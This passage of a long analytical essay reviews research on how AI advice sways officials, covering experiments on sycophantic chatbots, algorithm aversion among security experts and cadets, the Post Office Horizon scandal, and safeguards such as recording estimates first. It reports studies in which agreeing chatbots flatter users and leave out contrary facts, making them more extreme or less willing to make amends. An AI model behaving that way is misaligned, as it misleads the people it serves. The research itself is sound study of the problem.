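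In the gun-control figures, agreement made attitudes 2.7 points more extreme and disagreement made them 2.3 points less extreme, so nearly half of the total difference came from the chatbot that disagreed. If the same proportion held for quarrels, agreement alone would account for about 0.8 of the 1.5 points. That is only a rough guess, because quarrels and gun control are different subjects.

The amount of sycophancy matters too. Ordinary models did not make political attitudes significantly more extreme, and they moderated economic choices. Models instructed to agree did clearer harm. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average.

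Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that ordinary chatbots can be dangerous too, not only those specially built to flatter. In it, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The agreeing chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Compared with people who talked to a disagreeing chatbot, those who talked to the agreeing one felt more in the right, by about a point on the seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to make amends.

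The kind of task probably explains this. A person estimating a tax bill lacks facts and arithmetic, which even a flattering model will supply. After a quarrel, people usually lack the other person's side of the story, and Cheng and colleagues found that agreeing replies were less likely to mention it. In the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used, people needed an example that contradicted their theory, and the default chatbot seldom gave them one. Whether a sycophantic model helps or harms may therefore depend on whether it leaves out what the user is missing.

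As in the number puzzle, the tone of the advice seems to matter much less than its content. In an experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues found that whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt. Rathje and colleagues separated facts from validation in their third experiment. The agreeing chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeing one when both supplied facts, but not when they only praised or objected. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of a chatbot's effect on choices, and flattery the worst.

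This is a problem for any account in which a machine's authority comes from its cold, impersonal presentation. The minister's three tidy pages would probably have influenced her about as much in a chatty tone, as long as they still left out the field hospitals. A report from an ordinary model that included the hospitals on the third page might have made her less eager to mobilise, even with repeated assurances that her concerns were well founded.

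### A minister is not an online volunteer

None of these experiments involved a powerful person, a decision with grave consequences or a position that someone had taken in public.

The stakes were low by design, usually no more than a few dollars in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks. In a preprint of the paper on quarrels, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked people to recall ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, partly to spare them distress and partly so that their beliefs could shift. A minister with a settled view may be harder to sway, which would weaken the effect of both agreement and the contrary points that moderated the volunteers' choices.

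The volunteers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had also committed themselves to very little. They clicked a button to show which way they were leaning, and a few minutes later they could change their minds without anyone noticing. If the minister has told half the cabinet that war is coming, she would have to explain a change of mind to them. It would be easier to look for reasons to keep her view, and a chatbot can supply those too.

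A well-briefed minister might also get less new information along with the flattery than the participants did. The ordinary chatbot had a larger moderating effect on participants who had got a question about the task wrong beforehand (0.36 standard deviations) than on those who had got it right (0.19), perhaps because people who understood less had more to learn. That difference may be due to chance.

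Power also matters in a more practical way, because a minister can end a conversation with a chatbot when it becomes irritating, switch to another system, or tell an aide to deal with it. Volunteers assigned to a chatbot in the experiments had to talk to it for at least two and a half minutes, and they heard contrary considerations partly because they had to stay.

She also gets her human advice from people who work for her. In the experiment with labels, the human adviser was a stranger with nothing to gain by agreeing, so readers had no reason to discount the agreement as she might discount an ambitious staff officer's. To find out whether a machine's agreement would make her surer than the officer's, researchers would have to show real officials the same memo agreeing with them, attributed sometimes to an AI system and sometimes to a subordinate whose career depends on them.

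## Do officials and officers trust machine analysis more than human analysis?

Some researchers have run part of that test on security experts, soldiers and cadets, who are much closer to power than online volunteers. They labeled each piece of analysis as coming from AI or from people, and compared what participants did with it. They didn't find out what each participant believed and supply analysis that agreed. The results are therefore direct evidence on whether officials find machines more convincing than people, but only indirect evidence on what happens when a machine agrees with them.

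### Deciding whether to use force

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, ran two survey experiments on American national-security experts, using imaginary crises between states. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when humans had, which is the opposite of what we would expect if AI gave the analysis false authority. If the minister's colleagues react the same way, "the system gives 85 per cent" will be a weaker argument for mobilising than "our analysts give 85 per cent".

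The experts also thought an accident in which a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops deserved retaliation more than one involving only human operators. Dietvorst's participants were similarly less forgiving of a statistical model's mistakes than of people's.

The first result could mean that the experts doubted the AI's analysis, or that they believed it but didn't want to start a fight because of a machine's analysis. To tell which, researchers could have the AI report that no attack is coming. Experts who doubt AI analysis should find that report less reassuring than the same report from human analysts, and so be more willing to fight, while experts who only dislike killing people on a machine's advice would have no reason to treat the two reports differently.

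An Israeli experiment came closer to real operations. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close copy of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy harm to civilians and their property. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

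These results seem to conflict with the testimony of B., the Israeli intelligence officer who trusted Lavender's statistics more than he trusted a grieving soldier. He may have been unusual, or months of war may have changed how he felt. Any aversion to machine analysis among senior Israeli commanders also couldn't have protected anyone if their reports didn't show which recommendations came from a machine.

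The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information about the target. According to the study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. The minister's three pages are full of detail, so she may have little of this aversion left. But the extra detail only brought the machine level with the human officers. If the machine's apparent objectivity had been adding authority, the machine would have come out ahead.

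### Forecasts by security professionals

The 70 national-security professionals in the last experiment by Logg and colleagues had a task closer to the minister's. Most worked for the American government, as employees or contractors, and their average age was 46. They and 301 people recruited online each made four estimates, saw some advice and then made the estimates again. One was the weight of a person in a photograph. The others were the chances of three events:

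| Event | Advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No (76,230) |
| A North American or EU government imposes sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on 29 December |
| Britain formally begins leaving the European Union before July 2017 | 54% | Yes, in March |

The researchers took the advice on the three events from a forecasting tournament and presented it as coming from either an algorithm or other people. The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 0.3 typical in research on advice. If a professional thought an attack was 70 per cent likely and gave a forecast of 85 per cent a weight of 0.1, their estimate would rise to only 71.5 per cent.

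This stubbornness made their forecasts worse. After advice from people, the two groups were about equally accurate. After advice from an algorithm, the online participants were more accurate than the professionals, who forecast much more often at work. Ignoring the advice would have helped on the sanctions question, where the advice of 12 per cent was badly wrong, but it reduced accuracy over the three forecasts as a whole.

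The experiment included only 70 professionals, so it could have missed a small preference for human or machine advice. Their reluctance to take either was much clearer, and it suggests that experienced officials are more likely to put too much trust in themselves than in a machine.

### Friend or enemy?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw pictures of planes and had to decide whether they belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which part of the plane was hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to answer.

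In most rounds, the participant answered and then got a second opinion, which was right or wrong at random. The researchers attributed it to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that source as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it. The participant could then change their answer or keep it.

How often people switched after AI advice depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured with quiz questions and questions about familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rising to 25 per cent in the middle and falling to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little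 trust it too much, and those who know a lot have learned its limits. If so, a minister who uses a chatbot every day but couldn't explain how it works may be in the group most likely to trust it too much.

The rise and fall is only a few percentage points, though, and there is little evidence about people with the highest scores. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The 16 per cent appears to be the model's prediction for someone with a perfect score on the background index, but nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9 out of 1. At 0.9, the published equation gives about 19 per cent, almost where the curve started.

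Some switches correct a mistake, so switching also isn't the same as trusting too much. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI were correcting a mistake in about half of their switches after AI advice, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. That background seems to have helped them choose which advice to take, which may matter more than how often they took it.

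People did not generally prefer the machine. They switched answers most often for the human analyst when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still undergoing testing. People who had answered every practice question correctly switched after 18 per cent of the AI's opinions and about 24 per cent of those from a well-tested human. They switched for the human expert about as often as everyone else did, although they had good reason to trust their own judgement.

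### The cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains many of the US Army's future leaders. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Share of answers switched | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| After advice from an AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| After advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
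| After advice from a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| After advice from an adviser still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

In the paper's summary statistics, the overall switching rates are 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public. These are about twice the rates above, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. By either count, cadets switched much less often than the public.

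Kahn and colleagues call the cadets better calibrated, meaning that their trust came closer to what the adviser deserved. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, but whether the adviser was a machine or a person made no significant difference. Neither factor affected how often the public switched. The cadets were also more enthusiastic than the public about AI's uses, but less inclined to think it more accurate than humans.

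Cadets were also less likely than the public to follow wrong AI advice. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the plane was enough to get the right answer, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

Calling the cadets "better calibrated" is still generous, because the advice was right or wrong at random however well tested the adviser was said to be. The cadets who trusted the well-tested adviser were sensibly relying on a description that had no bearing on its accuracy. Training may explain why the cadets did better than the public, but so may other differences. The cadets took the test three years later, when AI was much more familiar, and they all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries.

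Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. The cadets' count probably includes many who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it is weaker evidence that future officers trust AI too little than it first appears. The figure is 229 out of 516 rounds, and 516 is about the number of easy rounds in which the cadets should have received any AI advice, right or wrong (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). If the advice was right in half of them, the cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer and then reject the right one in 229 of about 258 rounds. That is hardly believable, since they got 77 per cent of the practice questions right.

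Surveys of the public may exaggerate how easily a machine can sway a trained officer. Horowitz and Kahn had defended using the public as a stand-in for military personnel because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to identify planes differently. But the cadets did behave differently, and so did the professionals in the forecasting experiment, who ignored an algorithm that had persuaded people online.

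### Analysts and senior officers

In *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023) studied how people work with AI recommendations while he was at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the American government. Experienced professionals made more accurate decisions when the AI explained more about its recommendations, but people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms.

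The participants also said they had relied more on the AI when it explained more, but their decisions showed that they hadn't. Officials could misjudge themselves in the same way when surveyed about how much they trust a machine.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports a survey experiment with more senior officers, who were attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges to prepare for high command. In October 2023, he asked them about AI for strategic decisions, including in crises that might escalate. He used a conjoint design, in which each officer judged descriptions of a system whose features varied at random, to work out how much each feature mattered. He describes varying nine such features in an earlier article on soldiers' trust in AI, the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*.

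The officers trusted AI more when its purpose wasn't lethal, it was precise, humans kept some control over it, and it had international oversight. Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. His results do suggest that officers consider a system's features before trusting it. They don't show whether officers would trust it more than human staff, because the officers rated AI systems rather than comparing the same advice from a machine and a person.

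Distrust doesn't always stop soldiers from using a system. In his Brookings article *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports that service members questioned the merits of working with machines in an imagined war against a major power. But according to the headline of a 2023 article of his, American officers can approve AI-enhanced technologies they don't trust. They might do so because a rival has something similar, or because their superiors have already paid for the technology. So an official who would tell a researcher that she distrusts the ministry's system may still bring its 85 per cent figure to a meeting.

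Soldiers may also pay the machine hardly any attention. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes Australian experiments from 2024 in which participants on a simulated battlefield chose whether to shoot, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* reports on experiments with such aids and found reason to question an assumption shared by optimists and pessimists, that soldiers will take notice of them. Such inattention is easy to believe in a firefight, but a minister who has asked for an assessment will presumably read at least the first page.

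### A minister is not a cadet either

On the whole, these studies don't support the idea that officials and officers trust machines more than people. When deciding whether to use force, American experts and Israeli personnel trusted AI somewhat less than human analysis, or at least acted on it less. Cadets treated the two about equally, and security professionals discounted both.

None of these studies set out to test politicians, and it isn't clear which participants a minister would resemble. An adviser with twenty years of experience is like the professionals, who barely responded to anyone's advice. But a minister who was a lawyer until the last election and moved to defence in the spring might forecast a neighbouring country's behaviour more like the online participants, who gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. The machine would then have more influence on the minister,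 who makes the decision, than on the adviser, who knows the most about that country.

Like the volunteers who talked to chatbots, the participants had no cherished belief to give up. The usual measurements make this gap worse because they can't detect the effect of agreement. In the aircraft experiments, researchers counted how often people switched their answers. A cadet who has answered "enemy" and then hears "enemy" from the AI has no reason to switch, even if he is now twice as sure. Weight on advice has the same weakness. If the minister's estimate is 85 per cent and the machine's is also 85, the formula divides by zero. To measure the effect of agreement, researchers would have to ask people how confident they are before and after the machine agrees with them, as Logg and colleagues did in their first experiment.

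The average distrust in these studies could also hide the pattern critics fear, in which officials trust AI more than people when it agrees with them. Suppose officials act on 70 per cent of human reports, whether or not they like the conclusions. They act on 90 per cent of AI reports that support what they already think, and 30 per cent of those that don't. If half the AI reports support their views, they act on 60 per cent of AI reports overall, compared with 70 per cent of human ones. A researcher who hadn't asked about their beliefs would conclude that officials are averse to algorithms.

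These percentages are invented, and in the Dutch experiments on teachers, an algorithm's label didn't make people noticeably more selective. But a minister who is generally sceptical of AI can respectably use that scepticism to dismiss a figure of 15 per cent, and nobody will make her apply it to a figure of 85 per cent.

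## Does a machine's verdict silence people who disagree?

An adviser can still correct a minister who trusts the machine only when it suits her, provided that he speaks up and she listens. When he saw the 85 per cent figure, he kept his doubts to himself. He may have begun to distrust his own judgement, or he may not have changed his mind but decided that speaking up was too risky. Even if he had spoken, she could have heard him out and still trusted the number.

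| | His private view | What he says | What the minister does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | Moves towards the machine's figure | Little or nothing | Goes ahead unopposed |
| Self-censorship | Stays the same | Nothing | Goes ahead unopposed |
| Being discounted | Stays the same | Objects | Goes ahead anyway |

Self-doubt and self-censorship look the same to the minister, since nobody objects in either case. To tell them apart, somebody would have to ask the adviser for his view in private, before and after he saw the figure.

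A leader's rank can silence people who disagree even without a computer. In the dispute over enemy strength in Vietnam, generals kept the estimate of enemy troops under 300,000 by giving orders. The machine matters only if it adds to the pressure people already feel from knowing what the leader wants.

### When the adviser doubts himself

Suppose the adviser puts the chance of an attack at 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3. He has known the minister's opinion for weeks and has already allowed for it. Then the simple machine, which is right 80 per cent of the time, predicts an attack. If the machine is independent and uses evidence he hasn't seen, he should multiply his odds by 4, which gives a 57 per cent chance. He has changed his mind without being silenced, and now thinks an attack is more likely than not.

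If the machine echoes the minister half the time, he should multiply his odds by only 1.5, which takes him to 33 per cent. An adviser who mistakes this machine for the independent one goes to 57 per cent and gives up a view that he should have kept. He has counted the minister's opinion twice without noticing. If she had simply repeated herself, he would have recognised the opinion as hers and not counted it again.

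The photograph experiments by Bogert and colleagues partly test this by labelling the same advice as either a machine's or a crowd's. In the second experiment, each of 514 people saw both labels, and they gave the algorithm more weight only on photographs that were hard to count. They also relied more on both kinds of advice when the photograph was hard. The adviser faces a harder question than any of these, and he can't answer it by counting.

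In the first two experiments, though, the advice was always exactly right, so people who yielded to it improved their answers. The algorithm also didn't seem to make them doubt themselves in general. As the first experiment went on, people advised by an algorithm became more confident in the guesses they made before seeing the advice than people advised by the crowd did. They also spent slightly less time on each photograph, so some may have been taking less care.

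Experts may be less likely to doubt their own judgment. The security professionals tested by Logg and colleagues hardly adjusted their answers to anyone's advice, and an adviser with twenty years' experience might not either. A new junior analyst at the ministry seems more likely to decide she has missed something.

### The burden of explaining yourself

An official who departs from a system's advice usually has to explain why, while one who follows it can point to the system. This can keep people quiet even when they still disagree. Ozer and colleagues cite a New Yorker story about a school therapist who said he would be unlikely to go against an AI system that rated a student as potentially suicidal, because he might be liable. His caution may be sensible, since a missed case could end in a death and a false alarm leads only to an awkward conversation. But he would also be reluctant to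 overrule a system he thought was poor, because he is worried about having to defend himself afterwards.

Suppose that being proved wrong would hurt the adviser one and a half times as much as being proved right would help him. Speaking up is then worthwhile if he is more than 60 per cent sure of his view (0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5). Suppose also that the machine's figure doubles the harm of being proved wrong, because the minutes would show that he had disagreed with both the minister and the system. He now needs to be more than 75 per cent sure (0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3). If he has read the half-echoing machine correctly, he is 67 per cent sure that this is only an exercise. That would have been enough for him to speak up before the machine gave its figure, but now he keeps quiet, although he still thinks the minister is probably wrong.

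A numerical output can add to the burden on someone who disagrees. Surden objects to risk scores partly because of their "false precision", since a number may have little practical meaning. The adviser objects that this looks like last year's exercise and that nobody has moved any field hospitals. That may be a better argument than the 85 per cent, but he may feel he needs a number of his own before he can speak.

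Ozer and colleagues tested public reactions and didn't find the uneven burden. People didn't blame a judge significantly more for overruling an algorithm than for following it, and neither choice affected how likely they were to vote for the judge in an election. In the follow-up study, most of the sample had too little trust in experts to blame the judge more for overruling the algorithm.

So an official who keeps quiet for fear of the public may have little to fear. But the adviser answers to the minister, who can leave him out of the next meeting and may be much less forgiving than a survey respondent reading about a judge. The fear alone could also be enough, as Albright suggests it was for the bail judges in Kentucky.

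It is sometimes fair to make people justify disagreeing with a machine. In the admissions experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who preferred their own forecasts to the statistical model's usually did worse. Requiring them to explain themselves before departing from the model would probably have improved their results. Such a requirement does harm when nobody has shown that the system deserves to be trusted by default, as with the minister's figure.

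### In the meeting

Chivvis and Kavanagh ran a workshop that was closer to a real meeting than the experiments were. Technology and regional experts worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan with the help of a hypothetical AI assistant. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that too much confidence in such a system could lead a group to converge on its assessment, and that the pressure to agree, especially when time was short, might sideline even the most experienced experts. That is a prediction, though, and the participants were themselves wary of the system.

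Workshop participants also discussed who owns the machine. An AI adviser tends to reflect the assumptions of the people who built it, so the agency that develops one could gain influence over the others. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the richest agencies to build the best systems, which in the United States could mean the Department of Defense. A foreign ministry official might then lose an argument partly because his ministry has no machine of its own.

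People can lose such arguments even when no machine's output contradicts them. When an officer on the USS Vincennes said that the approaching plane might be commercial, the only response was a raised hand.

The evidence is thinnest on the situation that matters most here, where a subordinate faces a leader and a machine that agree with each other. Bogert's participants typed their guesses alone. In the first two Dutch experiments on dismissing a teacher, about nine people in ten set the algorithm's score aside, but no head teacher had told them that she agreed with it. The judge in the blame experiments had no superior. People seem quite willing to override a machine when nobody senior has endorsed its answer, but none of these studies show whether they would still do so if their boss had endorsed it.

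Researchers could test this by having a commander state his view of a case to groups of officers. Some groups would hear only his view, some would also receive a memo from an aide who agreed with him, and others would instead receive an AI assessment that agreed in the same wording as the memo. The researchers would record each officer's private opinion before and after, what he said aloud, and what the commander decided. If officers stopped disagreeing in their private answers, that would suggest self-doubt or honest learning. If they still disagreed privately but didn't say so in discussion, that would suggest self-censorship. The aide's memo is needed to separate the effect of the machine from the effect of any second opinion, since two opinions are harder to contradict than one.

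### The sub-postmasters and Horizon

Sub-postmasters at the British Post Office spoke up, but for years it did them little good. From 1999 their branches used Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system with faults that could make money appear to be missing. In *Post Office scandal*, Lloyd puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000, above the earlier count of 736, and reports that some went to prison, some were financially ruined, and some took their own lives.

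Horizon is a good example of what can happen when an institution sets a computer's records against a person's word. It is only a partial example of the concern here, because it produced account balances, not judgments about whether a leader was right.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Williams found that the original version of Horizon could produce gains and losses that were "illusory rather than real", and that some senior and more junior employees knew or should have known this. Yet for practical purposes the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" until it replaced that version in 2010. Some employees also knew that the replacement had faults, according to RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*.

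Suppose the screen in a village post office showed a shortfall of £20,000. The sub-postmaster could swear that she hadn't taken the money, but she couldn't see the bug, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might have revealed it. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, an article by a member of the House of Lords, explains that defendants had to tell a jury what was wrong with Horizon when all they could do was point to the shortfall. It also summarises Mr Justice Fraser's point in the High Court that people without access to the system had to say how it was unreliable, while the Post Office, which had access through Fujitsu, had no similar duty to reveal what might be wrong with it.

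Sub-postmasters formed an action group in September 2009, a few months after the magazine Computer Weekly told the stories of seven of them. *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that the Post Office kept calling Horizon "robust" until the group's High Court case established in 2019 that it was unreliable. Courts overturned convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash the rest. Acting together probably helped because the same complaint from hundreds of branches suggested a software fault, whereas a court trying one sub-postmaster saw only a single unexplained shortfall, which looked like theft.

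### A rule that computers work

English law made the sub-postmasters' position worse. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who wanted to use a computer-generated document in a criminal trial to prove that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office began prosecuting people on Horizon evidence in 2000. According to Solicitors Journal, it had argued for the change when the Law Commission, the official body that proposes legal reforms, consulted on it.

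The Law Commission had concluded in 1997 that section 69 served "no useful purpose". Courts already presumed that mechanical instruments were working properly, and the Commission thought this would cover computers too and that repeal wouldn't be too hard on defendants. The barrister Paul Marshall, who represented many sub-postmasters, argues that the Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are visible to the person at the keyboard and that most come from what that person typed. If both were true, a defendant could usually describe the error to the court. But the people Horizon wrongly made look like thieves couldn't see its bugs.

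In *Evidence from computers*, Mason writes that the presumption effectively "magics" computer output into truth. He begins with a man who bought a fish supper in Girvan, Scotland, but whose bank statement placed him in Devon, 450 miles away. Lawyers could challenge the presumption if they knew how. In 2009 Mason represented a bank customer trying to recover £2,100 withdrawn from cash machines. He brought photocopies of the page and a half on presumptions in his own textbook, because he expected neither the judge nor his opponent to have read it. The judge agreed that one should be wary of taking the presumption at face value.

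A legal presumption is different from the machine heuristic. A judge who privately thought that computers were always going wrong would still have had to start by assuming that this one hadn't. Lawmakers may have adopted the rule because they found computers trustworthy, but the main reason Mason gives is that section 69 caused problems for prosecutors.

### The machine or the institution?

The Ministry of Justice blames the Post Office more than the legal presumption that computers work correctly. It says the miscarriages of justice came from "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", and that no change to the presumption could protect people against a party that misleads the court. The fact that employees knew about the bugs supports this view. Horizon's apparent objectivity can't have fooled them, so they must have had other reasons to defend it.

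The Post Office's later conduct also looks like self-protection. It spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In 2015 it sacked Second Sight, the independent forensic investigators examining Horizon, and ended its mediation scheme.

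Before Horizon, some branches used a simpler program called Capture, which ran on floppy disks. A 2024 report by the consultancy Kroll found that it too was likely to be faulty. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish telling the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal. In one of the cases, the convicted woman had died and her elderly husband was waiting for the result. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that by June an influential group was telling the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe. After the Horizon scandal, hardly anyone in Britain can have thought Post Office computers were beyond question, so the machine's authority is a poor explanation for the Post Office's opposition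 to the appeal.

Capture is also a problem for people who blame the legal presumption that computers work. Branches used it from 1992 to 2000, when section 69 still required proof that they did. If those convictions were unsafe, that requirement hadn't been enough to prevent them.

Still, the Post Office needed other people to accept its figures, and the machine's authority helped persuade them. Courts convicted people on records that the Post Office didn't have to prove were reliable. Under section 69, it would have had to show that Horizon was working properly, and the defence could have questioned whoever said so. A witness might have lied, but a lie on the record is easier to expose than a fault that nobody has to mention, and some employees who knew about the bugs might not have been willing to lie. The presumption that Horizon was reliable made it easy to conceal the bugs, which kept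 defendants from finding the evidence they needed to overcome that presumption.

The first volume of the inquiry's report covers the human impact and compensation, so it doesn't explain why the employees who knew said so little. Some may have feared for their jobs, and others may have thought the bugs too rare to matter. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid more than £1.7 billion to over 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. In October the government announced an independent investigation into the software used before Horizon.

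### The presumption in 2026

The presumption remained in place after the scandal. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on it in January 2025, and in February 2026 a peer complained in the Lords that the ministry was taking too long to act on them. That month a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

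On 10 March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. Under her amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill, a court could have admitted such evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after talks with the minister responsible, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, had the impression that the minister meant to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He said this would leave in place the "absurdity" of holding computer evidence to be reliable when everyone knows it often isn't.

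The government's main worry is that computers are everywhere, and making prosecutors prove that each one worked could slow down trials for fraud and rape. Arbuthnot answered with comparisons that the minister had sent him. French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German courts require systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating such evidence. Criminal justice still functions in all three countries.

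The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the Criminal Procedure Rules, met ten days after the debate. Its *20 March 2026 minutes* (2026) contain no item on computer evidence, and the chair expected other reforms to occupy the members for months. The committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) show that it agreed its rules couldn't decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. If the same limit applies to computer evidence, new rules could make it easier to challenge a system but couldn't remove the presumption, which also comes from the common law.

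Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how somebody harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. The minister's adviser has the same difficulty. He can say the 85 per cent looks wrong, but he can't say why unless he can see the request, the data and any earlier runs.

### When the machine is on the dissenter's side

A machine can also protect someone who disagrees. A junior analyst who would never tell the minister she is wrong might be willing to tell her that the system's estimate is only 15 per cent. The minister then has to explain why she is departing from the system, so the uneven burden works in the analyst's favour. The State Department's intelligence bureau did much the same in 1963, when it used McNamara's own kind of statistics to argue against him.

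In Kentucky's bail decisions, a judge who releases a defendant takes a risk she could have avoided by locking him up. If Albright is right that the algorithm's recommendation made judges feel protected, it may have helped some of them do what they already thought was right but had been afraid to do.

Even when a machine's verdict supports the leader's view, it can give an objector something safer to criticise. "The model has no data on the medical depots" is easier to say to a minister than "you have misjudged this". People also tend to quickly lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, so an adviser who can point to one clear error in its output may get further than by questioning a colleague's judgement.

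The protection depends on whether the machine's verdict can differ from the leader's view. In 30 of the 100 imaginary crises used earlier, the neighbour is only exercising and the adviser is right. The independent machine's verdict supports him in 24 of those 30, and the verdict of the machine that echoes the minister half the time supports him in 12. If an aide runs the independent machine five times and shows the meeting an "attack" verdict if any run produces one, the verdict shown supports the adviser in about 10. The machine that only restates what the minister already knew never produces a verdict that supports him.

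The adviser would be in a stronger position if he could run the system himself, or if someone were assigned to use it to make the opposing case. He would still need a minister who was more tolerant of contrary answers than McNamara was in 1963.

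## What keeps a machine's agreement from counting for too much?

An adviser who can run the system himself has some protection against the minister's 85 per cent, but only if he notices a problem and has the nerve to raise it. Less would depend on him if there were a routine safeguard. Some safeguards are meant to keep the output from depending on the minister's view. Others are meant to temper her confidence, encourage people who disagree to speak up, or counter the belief that the output is neutral. The evidence for these safeguards is uneven.

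### Writing the estimates down first

The easiest safeguard is for the minister and the adviser each to write down a probability before they see the machine's output. This should limit how far the output moves them, and it makes it harder for the adviser to drop his view quietly. If the minister writes 70 percent and the adviser writes 25, their disagreement is on record before they see the output.

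Experiments mostly support the idea that people defer less to a machine if they form their own view first. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice from an AI if they had already made a provisional decision. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites two more studies, one by Green and Chen and one by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people stuck more closely to an algorithm's recommendation when they saw it at the start.

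But people still move a long way from their first estimate after seeing an AI's. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave their own estimates and then moved about halfway to the AI's, and further under time pressure. An adviser who did the same would go from 25 per cent to about 56 after seeing an AI estimate of 85. That might be sensible if the advice were good, but *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an earlier experiment and finds that deciding first can improve people's reliance on an AI without helping them tell when the AI's estimate is better than their own.

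These experiments mostly concern advice that pulls people away from their own answer, whereas the minister's problem is advice that agrees with her. For her, the written estimate is mainly useful as a record. If she wrote 70 before reading the page and says 90 afterwards, a colleague can ask what on the page justified the 20-point increase. She should probably write the estimate privately, though, because she may feel she has to defend a figure she has announced to the whole room.

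### Who asks the question

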